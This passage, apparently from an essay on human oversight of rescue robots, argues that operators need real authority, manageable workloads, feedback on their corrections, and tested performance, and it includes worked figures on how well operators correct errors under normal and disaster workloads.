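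Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer can intervene only if she can see that something is wrong and has the power to change it. A commander lacks that power if she spots a dangerous beam but needs permission from headquarters to stop the robot, and she lacks the understanding if she has a stop button but no camera image. The service should give her both. It should also protect her from punishment when she stops a mission in good faith and it turns out to have been safe, because otherwise she has a personal reason to let doubtful actions continue.

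The service also has to match the workload to the time available. In the example with 120 requests, the operator is three hours short, and asking them to be more careful would not fix that. The service could hire more operators, use fewer robots or let software handle the reversible decisions.

Overseers also need to know what their corrections achieve. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback mattered. A redesigned interface let them choose which conversations to review and share examples with each other, which made the work more interesting. But they remained unsure of their effect, and the assistant had been updated with their feedback only once. The study was small and the stakes were low, but robot operators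 could similarly lose interest if the map errors they report are never corrected.

Training should cover the robot's known weaknesses, and operators should be tested to see whether it worked. Suppose a robot makes 20 errors in 1,000 recorded decisions. When tested at the normal workload, the operators correct 12 of these errors but change five correct decisions to wrong ones. That leaves 13 errors, so the service has a reason to keep them in the loop. When tested at the workload of a major disaster, they correct eight errors but change 20 correct decisions to wrong ones, which leaves 32 errors. The service would have to change the arrangement for disasters, even though it works on ordinary days. Both tests should count serious errors separately from short delays.

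An institution that tests itself may choose easy cases, so an outside body should select some of the cases and see the results. Small rescue services may not be able to afford such testing alone, but services that use the same robot could share a test, and the manufacturer could supply recordings of known failures. Each service would still have to test its own staffing and workload, because an operator who performs well with four robots may fail with twenty.

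If the tests show that people cannot oversee the robot well enough, the service can restrict the robot to reversible actions, add automatic protections or decide not to use it. Digi.no likewise argues that organisations should document actual control, and that not using a system is sometimes the most responsible choice. A senior official should make and sign that decision because the official, unlike the operator, can change the staffing, software and rules.
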